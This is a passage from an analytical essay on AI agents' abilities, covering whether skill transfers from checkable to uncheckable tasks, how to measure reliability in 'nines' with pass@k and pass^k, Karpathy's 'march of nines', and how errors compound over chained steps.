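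Some recent results look like transfer. Within a year, models moved from clearly below METR's bar for evaluation design to about level with it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by thezvi, says that Gemini's newest models are the best available at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis of it. In her experience, they pick out the findings that matter and sometimes propose follow-up work she hadn't thought of. Choosing what to highlight in an analysis takes judgment that no test suite covers.

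None of this shows what caused the improvement. Skills learned from mathematics and code may have carried over to these tasks, pretraining may have improved, or labs may have trained directly on similar tasks, using language models as judges. A lab could distinguish these explanations using its training records, but an outside evaluator sees only the finished model.

Piper also ran an informal test that suggests a more complicated explanation for writing. She gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel, and found that they wrote better when she asked them to predict what came next than when she asked them to write it. She thinks a request to write triggers the models' usual showy habits. If she is right, the models already had some of the ability, and later training made it harder to reach. For a task like this, training would have taught the models bad habits rather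 than simply failing to improve their writing.

Another problem is that benchmarks favour work that software can score, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. So there are many measurements on the verifiable side of the supposed frontier, but the evidence on the other side consists of a handful of tasks and many anecdotes.

The few existing judgments often record only whether work passes a threshold, which can hide gradual progress. If models' evaluation designs went from hopeless to nearly good enough over three years, the number of useful designs would be zero the whole time, and then it might rise quickly. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said that a fuller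 understanding needs much more work.

### Measurable results, missing ideas

A clear numerical result does not guarantee that agents will do a task well. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tried several models on a research task where agents could measure each result and try to improve on it. In earlier experiments the agents had struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they paid too much attention to changes other people had already proposed. This time the company cut off their internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and everything in the winning entries resembled techniques already in the literature.

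A defender of Karpathy's argument can reply that such research is often not fully verifiable in his sense, because he requires many cheap attempts as well as a score, and experiments in AI research can be slow and expensive. If that is right, knowing only that a task has a measurable outcome doesn't help much in predicting whether agents will succeed at it.

Greenblatt responds by treating the need for new ideas as a separate dimension. Some jobs consist of many small improvements, each of which a test can confirm. In others, most of the work is finding a good idea to start from, and small adjustments to a bad idea don't help. When he asked agents to improve something that experts had already optimised, the agents spent most of their time on minor adjustments and made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week.

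The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to argue that agents can't have new ideas. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs many of them, although a mathematician was also working on that problem. Mathematics may differ from AI research in that it can be checked in smaller steps. Lean can confirm a single intermediate result within a long proof, so an agent can find out early whether part of an idea works. With a new training method, the agent learns whether the idea was any good only after running an experiment, whose result may be noisy. If so, quick and frequent checks make it easier to search for ideas, and verifiability is an important factor in invention but not the only one.

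### Other explanations for the same pattern

Several other properties tend to go along with checkability, and any of them might be doing some of the work.

One factor is what labs choose to train on. Karpathy added this to his own account in a 2026 talk at Sequoia Ascent, an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He said that a model's abilities depend both on what can be verified and on what labs choose to put into the training mix. For example, GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, which he attributed to a large number of chess games that OpenAI had added to the training data. Chess was just as verifiable before the improvement, so verifiability can't explain the change. Users therefore have to find out by trial whether the labs covered a given task.

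Labs choose what to work on partly for commercial reasons. In April 2026 Karpathy attributed the progress in coding to its clear rewards and to its value to business customers, which leads labs to put much of their effort into it. Commercial value can't be the whole explanation, since few customers pay for proofs in pure mathematics. But labs have other motives for working on mathematics, including prestige and the hope that the reasoning skills will be useful elsewhere.

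The amount of available data also affects which tasks agents do well. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, along with discussions of what went wrong with it. Greenblatt attributes agents' skill at breaking into computer systems partly to their extensive specialised knowledge of the field. By contrast, few people have written down how they decide that a proposed AI evaluation is worth running, so METR's evaluation-design task has few examples to learn from, in addition to lacking an automatic check.

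The agent may also lack context. METR compares its measured agents to a new employee or an outside contractor, who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of the job. A model that designs evaluations for METR may lack information about what METR's researchers already have and what they need. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original, more checkable tasks, and missing context could explain that gap too. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

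Finally, agents can fail at checkable tasks for reasons unrelated to verifiability. METR (2026) found that agents could manage tasks of similar length in mathematics and software, but only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. Software can often check whether an agent has changed a setting or filled in a form, but the agent will still fail if it can't find the right button.

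The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also don't closely match how easy the tasks are to check. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Existing benchmarks can't show whether verifiability explines which tasks agents do well, because easily checked tasks tend to have other properties that could also explain the results. Ordinary programming tasks, for example, are easy to check, but they are also common in the training data, valuable to customers and fairly self-contained. Tasks with only some of these properties are more informative. The table shows how well agents should do at two such tasks if just one of the properties fully explained their performance.

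| If agents' success depended only on... | A checkable task unlike anything in training | An uncheckable task that labs had trained on heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores in training | Poorly, until they practise it | Poorly |
| Checking their own work as they go | Well, if they can run the check | Poorly |
| What labs choose to train on | Poorly | Well |
| Having the right context | Well, with enough background | Well, with enough background |

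A researcher could create the checkable task by inventing a small programming language and writing a program that tests solutions. No existing model would have been trained on the language. The researcher would then make four copies of one openly available model. The first would train on a set of problems, with the tests scoring its attempts. The second would train on the same problems for the same number of attempts, but a language model would score them against written criteria. The third would train on worked solutions by human experts, and the fourth would get no extra training.

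Each copy would then attempt new problems in the language, with permission to run the tests on half of the problems and not on the other half. If the copy that trained on test scores is far ahead even when it can't run the tests, Karpathy's account of training is right. If all four copies do well with the tests and badly without them, most of the benefit comes from checking during the work, as Greenblatt's observation implies. Giving half of the runs notes from an experienced user of the language would show how much context matters.

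To measure transfer, the researcher would also set tasks that have no automatic check, such as choosing between two designs for a large program or criticising someone else's design. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. If practice with test scores raises these grades above the untrained copy's, and not just the test results, skill has spread from scored to unscored work. The experts should grade on a scale, so that the grades reflect improvement even in answers that aren't yet useful.

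The results might not hold for the largest models, which may generalise better than a model small enough for an outside researcher to train. Labs could repeat the experiment on their own systems. Outside researchers can also do part of it without training a model, by giving existing agents the same tasks with and without the ability to run tests.

METR (2025) scored agents' finished code changes with automatic tests and also judged by hand whether a project could accept each one without substantial further work. Repeating this on the same tasks with each new generation of models would help with the question of transfer, because it would show whether the quality that people judge is rising along with the test scores or falling behind them.

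## Reliability counted in nines

Agents sometimes fail even at the kinds of task that suit them, so users also need to know how often. Engineers describe high reliability in nines, where 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. If the online shop from the first section gave an agent 1,000 jobs, the agent would fail at 100 of them with one nine of reliability, 10 with two and 1 with three. A failure rate of *f* corresponds to −log₁₀ *f* nines, so 95% success is about 1.3 nines and 50% is 0.3.

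The number of nines depends on what counts as one attempt, so a claim that a system has reached three nines means little without the unit. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that human drivers make a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. That is 5.6 nines if each mile is an attempt, but 4.6 if each ten-mile trip is.

Showing that a system has many nines also takes many runs. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so 20 successes in 20 runs don't establish even one nine (90%) with 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 at that confidence level takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

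Those runs need to cover many different tasks, because repeating a task reveals little about other tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks made the average success rate look about three times more precise than it was.

### Two agents with 90% success

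Two very different agents can both score about 90% on a benchmark that runs each task once. A consistent agent might solve the same nine tasks out of ten every time and always fail the tenth, while an erratic agent might have a 90% chance of solving each task on any attempt.

Researchers can tell them apart by running each task several times and calculating two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^k, read as "pass hat k", is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has probability *p* of success, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

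| Attempts (*k*) | Consistent agent: pass@k and pass^k | Erratic agent: pass@k | Erratic agent: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 8 | 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |

The erratic agent is the better choice for a shop that can reliably check the results. The shop can run the agent again whenever the check fails, and each extra attempt adds a nine. Retrying doesn't help the consistent agent, because it fails at the same jobs every time, but the shop can find out which jobs those are and give them to a person.

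Without a check, the erratic agent is harder to use because any job might fail. If it runs the same job every night, it has a 48% chance of getting through a week without a failure.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task more than *k* times and calculate the fraction of groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. Six of the ten pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%, which Milletarì and Kundu show is too high on average because squaring in effect sometimes counts the same run twice.

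A larger error comes from averaging over the tasks, then raising the average to the power *k*. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of tasks and 80% on the rest, so its average is 35%. Squaring that average gives 12%, but the agent would succeed twice in a row 19% of the time, mostly on the easier tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that differences between tasks can only push pass^k above the average raised to the power *k*. It suggests using the gap, which also indicates how far an agent is from being purely erratic, to detect such differences.

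### How consistent agents are

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k because a company that uses agents for customer service needs them to handle the same request correctly every time. In the benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes records, and has to follow the company's rules. Software then compares the final database with the correct one.

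OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the share of tasks solved in all eight runs, was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 61% if it had solved the same tasks every time, and about 2% if every task had an independent 61% chance of success on each run.

Later studies repeated tasks with newer agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. *GRADUS* (2026) reports results on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) covers 50 tasks in which the agent operates a computer. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software changes selected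 because they are hard for current models.

The last column of the table shows how often all *k* runs would succeed if the agent had the same chance on every task.

| Agent and type of task | Source | One run succeeds | *k* | All *k* runs succeed | If every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail customer service | Yao and colleagues | 61% | 8 | 25% | 2% |
| Devstral-2, bug reports | Bjarnason and colleagues | 63.5% | 5 | 49.1% | 10% |
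| Claude Opus 4.5, customer service | *GRADUS* | 90% | 3 | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks | Li and colleagues | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Kimi-K3, business tasks | Li and colleagues | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | Under 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, operating a computer | *cua-speedrun* | 87.2% | 5 | 84% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hard software changes | Vrdoljak and colleagues | 23.4% | 5 | 15% | Under 0.1% |
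| Claude Opus 5.5, hard software changes | Vrdoljak and colleagues | 26.6% | 5 | 9% | 0.1% |

All of these agents were more consistent than the last column predicts, so their failures were concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent. It solved 42 of the 50 computer tasks in all five runs and six in none, so its results varied between runs on only two tasks. Allowing it five attempts instead of one raised its success rate only from 87.2% to 88%.

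Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B was much more erratic. On the business tasks, a single run succeeded 51.7% of the time. The model solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, but only 10.9% in all 20.

Agents with similar averages can differ a lot in consistency. Claude Opus 5 beats Kimi-K3 by nine percentage points on a single run and by 30 when all 20 runs have to succeed. On the hard software changes, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned full credit in all five runs on more tasks than Opus 5.5 did.

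Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Opus 5.5 suits users who can make several attempts and check them, and Astra suits those who need a single attempt to be right. The advice about single attempts is questionable, since Opus 5.5 earned full credit slightly more often on a single attempt. Astra's consistency is more useful to someone who runs the same job repeatedly or already knows which jobs it can do.

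*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) covers the largest set of models, analysing METR's repeated runs of 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of runs, the model succeeded every time or failed every time. The expected figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person.

The most likely reason that repeated runs of a task agree is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that runs launched together may share infrastructure, which could also make their results agree. Repeated runs are also relevant to whether the risk of failure changes during a task, which a later section discusses.

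Requiring consistency also shortens the tasks that an agent can handle. According to Zhao, a study by Merlet Echavarría used METR's data to find the task length at which agents have an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which they have an even chance of succeeding once.

### Why runs differ, and whether agents are improving

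A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so two runs of the same task can take different paths. Developers can set the model to always choose the most likely word, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that results still varied with this setting. Small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which word ranks as most likely. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then used different strategies.

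An agent's score on the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten repetitions. A developer who runs a benchmark once before and once after a change could easily mistake this variation for a two- or three-point improvement.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for progress in reliability across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Over many runs, the consistent agent described above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64.

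Consistency remained low across the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The formula may also contribute, since it gives a perfect consistency score to a weak model that fails every time.

The researchers also reworded instructions without changing their meaning, and many models' results changed. Their reliability score combines consistency, resistance to such changes, and how well models' stated confidence matches their results. The score improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and almost none on a test of general assistant work.

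Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks. Its success rate on a single run rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 runs barely changed. The training seems to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve, rather than enabling it to solve new ones. Such training would help an agent whose results vary between runs, but would do little for one that fails the same tasks every time.

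### The march of nines

Karpathy bases his claim about nines on his work at Tesla, where he led the self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022. In the interview with Patel, he recalls a ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo self-driving car around 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was close to ready. More than a decade later, he considered self-driving far from finished. He also mentions an impressive demonstration from 1986, in which a truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads.

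Karpathy calls this the gap between demo and product. A demo has to work while people are watching, often on a route or task its makers chose, but a product has to work in whatever situations its users encounter. Karpathy thinks the gap is largest where failures have serious consequences.

He describes closing the gap as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he says "every single nine is the same amount of work." He estimates that Tesla got through two or three nines during his five years there, and says that more remain.

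Telephone and computer engineers were counting reliability in nines long before this interview. They use "five nines" for a service that works 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. It is unclear whether Karpathy coined "march of nines". He had already compared agents with self-driving in a talk that Electrek (2025) reported in June 2025, saying that both would take a long time and predicting a "decade of AI agents" rather than a year.

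### Does each nine cost the same?

If each additional nine takes the same amount of work *c*, the failure rate falls exponentially with work. After work *w*, the rate is 10^(−*w*/*c*), so each unit of work removes the same share of the remaining failures.

Failures might instead follow a power law, in which the failure rate is proportional to *w*^(−*a*) for some exponent *a*. Cutting failures tenfold then takes 10^(1/*a*) times as much total work. With an exponent of 0.5, assumed here to keep the arithmetic simple, each nine takes 100 times as much work as the one before. The table shows the difference.

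| Nines | Total work if each nine costs the same | Total work under a power law with exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

If each nine takes the same amount of work, a team that reached the first in two years can expect to reach the third in six. Under this power law, the team would need a new method to reach the third nine, because no plausible increase in staff or computing power would be enough.

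Later nines will probably cost more to reach, because engineers usually have to observe a failure before they can fix its cause. With one nine, they see 100 failures in 1,000 runs, but with three nines they need 100,000 runs to see as many. Unless runs get cheaper, finding the same number of failures costs ten times more with each nine. The remaining failures may also have many rare causes, so each repair prevents fewer of them.

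Some changes can make later nines come faster. A better model can remove many kinds of failure at once, including some that nobody has observed. A car company with a growing fleet also encounters rare situations sooner. If it multiplies its fleet tenfold every two years, it could gain a nine every two years. Each nine would seem to take equal work when measured in years, even though it takes ten times as much driving as the last.

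We can't tell from Karpathy's experience at Tesla which of these possibilities is right. Two or three nines in five years is an average of 20 to 30 months each, but the average doesn't show whether the last nine took longer than the first. Years are also a poor measure of work, because the number of engineers, cars and computers may have changed. Karpathy also doesn't say whether he is counting nines per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre.

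News reports up to 2026 don't settle the matter either. Fortune's *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (2025) quotes Musk, Tesla's chief executive, describing progress that would fit a steady march if he meant "exponential" literally. A year later, CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) discussed a large miss in Musk's predictions. Missed forecasts are compatible with both curves, since a forecaster who underestimates how many nines remain will be too optimistic even if each one takes the same effort. A proper test would compare failures per mile with the engineering time, driving data and computing power behind each version of the software.

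Repeated attempts provide a small test for language models, if "work" means the number of attempts and a perfect check picks out any success. The erratic agent would then need one attempt for each nine, because every attempt cuts its failures tenfold. But if tasks vary in difficulty, so that the agent's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1). The agent then needs nine attempts to reach one nine, 99 to reach two and 999 to reach three.

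Real agents also gain less from each further attempt. Qwen3.8-27B failed 48.3% of the business tasks on one attempt and still hadn't solved 10.7% of them after 20. If every task had been equally hard, about one in two million would have remained unsolved after 20 attempts.

A power law through Qwen's two results has an exponent of about 0.5, the same as in the illustration. On that curve, the model would reach one nine after about 23 attempts and two nines after about 2,200. Two points aren't enough to show that failures follow such a curve, and if the model can never solve some tasks, it may never reach two nines.

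Besides retrying, developers can change the model. In 2024, GPT-4o failed about 39% of τ-bench's retail tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, failed about 10% of the tasks in τ²-bench. The tests are different, but if they were equally hard, the gain would be about 0.6 of a nine. Nobody has published how much work the improvement took.

Later nines will be hard to measure on benchmarks like these because they contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. If correct work is marked wrong on even 2% of a benchmark's tasks, an agent that never makes a mistake will score 98%, short of two nines (99%).

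### When one nine is enough

How many nines an agent needs depends on how much harm a failure does and who catches it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works unattended. They think this is why programmers adopted coding assistants so widely even though the assistants make mistakes.

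Suppose a job takes a person two hours. An agent does it instead, a reviewer spends ten minutes checking the result, and the person redoes the job if the agent got it wrong. With one nine of reliability, the job takes an average of 22 minutes of human time, which saves 98 minutes. A second nine would save only about 11 more, so it might not be worth pursuing if it took as much effort to achieve as the first.

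Now suppose nobody reviews the work, and each failure takes 100 hours to fix. With one nine, failures add an average of ten hours per job, five times the two hours it takes to do the job by hand. With two nines they add one hour, and with three nines six minutes. This agent is worth using only if it fails less than 2% of the time.

An agent can also gain a nine by recognising when it needs help. If an agent would fail 1% of its jobs but hands nine in ten of those to a person in time, only 0.1% go wrong. Karpathy thinks self-driving companies rely on people this way more than passengers realise. He told Patel that remote operators help the cars, though he did not know how often.

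An agent can ask for help with the right jobs only if it can predict which ones it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had generally got better at this on customer-service tasks, but not on general assistant work. An agent that predicts its failures badly will ask for help with jobs it could have done and finish others wrongly without asking.

### Is software like driving?

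One of Patel's objections to Karpathy's comparison was that mistakes in driving do more harm. Karpathy accepts this for "vibe coding", his name for letting AI write software without looking closely at the code. He disagrees about software that many people depend on, where a mistake could expose the personal data of hundreds of millions. Patel added that agents write code so fast that a catastrophic mistake made only once in seven years' worth of human work would happen much sooner than seven years. Both points are about how many nines software needs, not how much work each nine takes.

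Another objection is that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. If so, adapting agents to a new kind of work might be more like adapting a working self-driving car to another city. Karpathy isn't convinced, because language models still make mistakes and have many gaps. General knowledge could well make the first nine easier to reach without making the later ones any easier, since those depend on handling unusual cases.

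He does agree that software is far easier to change and distribute than anything physical. A company can run another copy of an agent without building another car. This should speed up adoption. It also makes testing cheaper, which matters if later nines require enormous numbers of runs.

Perhaps the most important difference is that software can often be checked before anyone uses it. A coding agent can discard a failed attempt and start over, which a car that misjudges a junction can't do. With a good check, an erratic agent can therefore gain nines with little extra effort. This advantage disappears when the check misses the error, or when the agent can't be allowed to practise on the real system, such as one that handles live payments.

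Karpathy said in that interview that agents couldn't yet replace an employee because "they just don't work". He has since become more positive about coding agents, but his 2026 remarks in the first section are about the size of the jobs agents can do, not how often agents fail, so they don't contradict the march of nines.

The error in his own app that withheld credits from customers who used two email addresses is a good example of a missing nine. Someone giving a demonstration would probably use one address throughout and never see the error. Finding such errors takes careful review or a lot of use.

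## The arithmetic of chained steps

The nines in the previous section describe the reliability of whole jobs. A job usually has fewer nines than its individual steps do, because every step adds another chance of failure.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, regardless of what happens at the other steps, and the job succeeds only if every step is right. Each step then multiplies the chance of success by *p*, so a job with *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*.

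| Step accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Similar figures recur along the diagonals because the chance of success depends almost entirely on the average number of mistakes per run, which is the number of steps times the error rate per step. An agent with 99% accuracy per step makes one mistake on average in a 100-step run, and so does an agent with 99.9% accuracy per step in a 1,000-step run. In both cases, about 37% of runs contain no mistakes. If the error rate is ε, then *p*^*n* is close to e^(−*n*ε). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a proof that the exact figure never exceeds this approximation.

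When mistakes are rare, a job with *n* steps that each fail at rate ε has a failure rate of roughly *n*ε. A ten-step chain therefore has about one fewer nine of reliability than its individual steps, and a 100-step chain has about two fewer. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time (four nines), a 100-step job succeeds about 99% of the time (two nines).

The payment upgrade from the first section has twenty steps. With 90% accuracy at each step, the agent would complete 12% of such upgrades correctly. With 95% it would complete 36%, with 99% it would complete 82%, and with 99.9% it would complete 98%. To get 99% of upgrades right, it would need 99.95% accuracy at each step.

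If some steps are harder than others, the end-to-end success rate is the product of their separate accuracies. Suppose the agent's accuracy is 95% on each of the seven steps that have no automatic check, and 99.5% on each of the other thirteen. It then completes 65% of upgrades. Making the thirteen perfect would raise that only to 70%, but raising the seven to 99% would bring it to 87%.

### How long a chain can get

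The formula also gives *H*, the number of steps in the longest chain an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*^*H* equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* × ln *p* = ln *s*, so *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*. This is Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The table rounds *H* to the nearest whole step.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
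|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | None |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

In each row, the length *H* is about ten times its value in the row above. For a small error rate ε, ln *p* is close to −ε, so *H* is roughly ln(1/*s*)/ε, or 0.69/ε at 50% success. Dividing the error rate by ten therefore multiplies the length by about ten.

The ratios between the columns are the same at every step accuracy. An agent can complete about three times as many steps at 50% success as at 80%, and 69 times as many as at 99%. The half-life model, which a later section tests against data on task length, predicts the same ratios.

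### Missile parts and generated words

Engineers used this arithmetic to explain weapon failures long before anyone applied it to language models. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten V-1 flying bombs, which Germany developed during the Second World War, all failed despite attempts to use high-quality parts. They credit Robert Lusser with explaining why. If a system works only when all its components work, its reliability is the product of their reliabilities. Engineers call this Lusser's law, or the product law for components in series.

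Carhart's *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (1952) applied the same reasoning to later weapons. A missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 works 5% of the time.

According to The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, Lusser told a reporter in the mid-1950s that people could never go to the moon because too much could go wrong. The first landing took place in July 1969, six months after he died.

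The multiplication was correct, but a system's reliability can improve greatly. Carhart reports that only two of the first eighteen V-2 rockets succeeded. Engineers made about 62,000 changes during production, and in combat the rocket worked 75% to 80% of the time. It had about 30,000 parts. If every part had to work, 75% reliability would mean that each part failed about once in 100,000 flights. More probably, the rocket could fly with some parts broken.

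In March 2023 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, made a similar argument about language models at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness's debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. If every token has a probability ε of leaving the set of acceptable answers, and the model can never return to it, then a text of *n* tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − ε)^*n*.

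Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that with a 1% error rate per token, the chance of a correct text would halve about every 70 tokens. Fewer than one in 1,000 texts of 700 tokens, roughly a page, would be correct. Models plainly do better than that, so either their error rate is far lower or they can recover from a bad token.

LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He doesn't think more training solves the problem, because developers can prepare a model for perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are too varied to prepare for. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making the argument in September 2025.

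One reply in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that a model reasoning in writing can revise a wrong answer. The chance of a correct final answer can therefore rise as the text gets longer. Another participant defends a narrower claim, that a model trained to imitate people's writing gets few examples of how to recover from its own kinds of mistakes. This objection was stronger against the models of 2023 than it is against current agents, which also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning.

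### Two readings of one formula

In the pessimistic reading, step accuracy stays fixed as the task gets longer. An agent with 99% step accuracy completes a 69-step task half the time, but a 690-step task only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Sinha and colleagues instead hold the success rate fixed and raise the accuracy of each step. Raising it from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a benchmark of single steps, but it doubles the task length at which agents succeed half the time, from 69 steps to 138. The next doubling takes another quarter of a percentage point, and the one after that an eighth. A benchmark of short tasks could therefore show progress levelling off while the length of tasks agents can complete grows exponentially, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title.

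A given improvement in per-step accuracy also adds more length when accuracy is already high. An extra 0.05 percentage points adds about four steps to the 50% length of an agent at 99%, but 693 steps for an agent at 99.9%.

Both readings follow from the formula, and which is more useful depends on how much work it takes to reduce the error rate per step. This is Karpathy's question about nines, applied to steps. If each additional nine takes the same amount of work, that amount of work always makes the achievable chain ten times longer. If errors follow the power law with exponent 0.5 from the previous section, length grows only with the square root of work, so doubling the length takes four times as much total work.

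The step accuracy required depends on the success rate the user needs. Sinha and colleagues mostly use a 50% success rate. For a 69-step task, that takes a step accuracy of about 99%, while a 99% success rate takes about 99.985%.

### When the assumptions fail

Miranda accepts the algebra and argues that the dispute is about whether its assumptions hold for real systems. There are four:

- steps fail independently of one another
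- step accuracy stays constant
- the task needs every step
- the agent never repairs a mistake

In their survey, Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, and its estimate is too low when errors cluster in the same runs. Suppose an agent misreads the shop's request in one run out of ten, gets all twenty steps wrong in those runs, and makes no mistakes in the others. Its accuracy at each step is 90%, so the formula predicts 12% success, but the agent actually succeeds in 90% of runs.

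PTC's *Product Rule*, a reference page for engineers, gives the example of a shock that tends to break two parts together. A system that needs both parts is then more reliable than the product rule predicts, while a system that needs only one is less reliable than the usual calculation for backups predicts. Similarly, when an agent's errors cluster, long chains are more likely to succeed, but a second attempt is less useful.

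*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compares the formula with results from agents that send requests to software services, using subtasks set both singly and in chains. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single subtasks. At that rate, the formula predicts success on 35% of 20-subtask chains, but GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of them. In pooled results, the prediction was almost exactly right for chains of two and 33 percentage points too low for chains of 20.

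Grading explains part of the gap, because a chain's score covers only the last subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on. The paper's other explanation is that an agent that completes the early subtasks in a given setting tends to complete the later ones too. The gap combines both effects, so it overstates how much the clustering of errors helps.

Errors can also be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. If a time limit makes an agent botch exactly one of the twenty steps in every run, a different one each time, every run fails, even though step accuracy is 95% and the formula predicts a 36% success rate.

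Dependence between errors can change the result only within limits. If every step has an error rate of ε, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is at most 1 − ε and at least 1 − *n*ε. For twenty steps at 99%, that range is 80% to 99%, and the formula gives 82%. Over a chain this short, dependence can therefore raise success far more than it can lower it.

If step accuracy *p* stays the same, positively correlated errors usually raise the chance of getting all *n* steps right above *p*^*n*. With two steps, that chance is exactly *p*² plus the covariance of their failures, so a positive correlation raises it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that positively correlated errors push success on long tasks below *p*^*n*. Its derivation correctly shows that correlation makes the number of mistakes vary more between runs, but at the same step accuracy, more mistakes in some runs usually leave more of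 the others with none.

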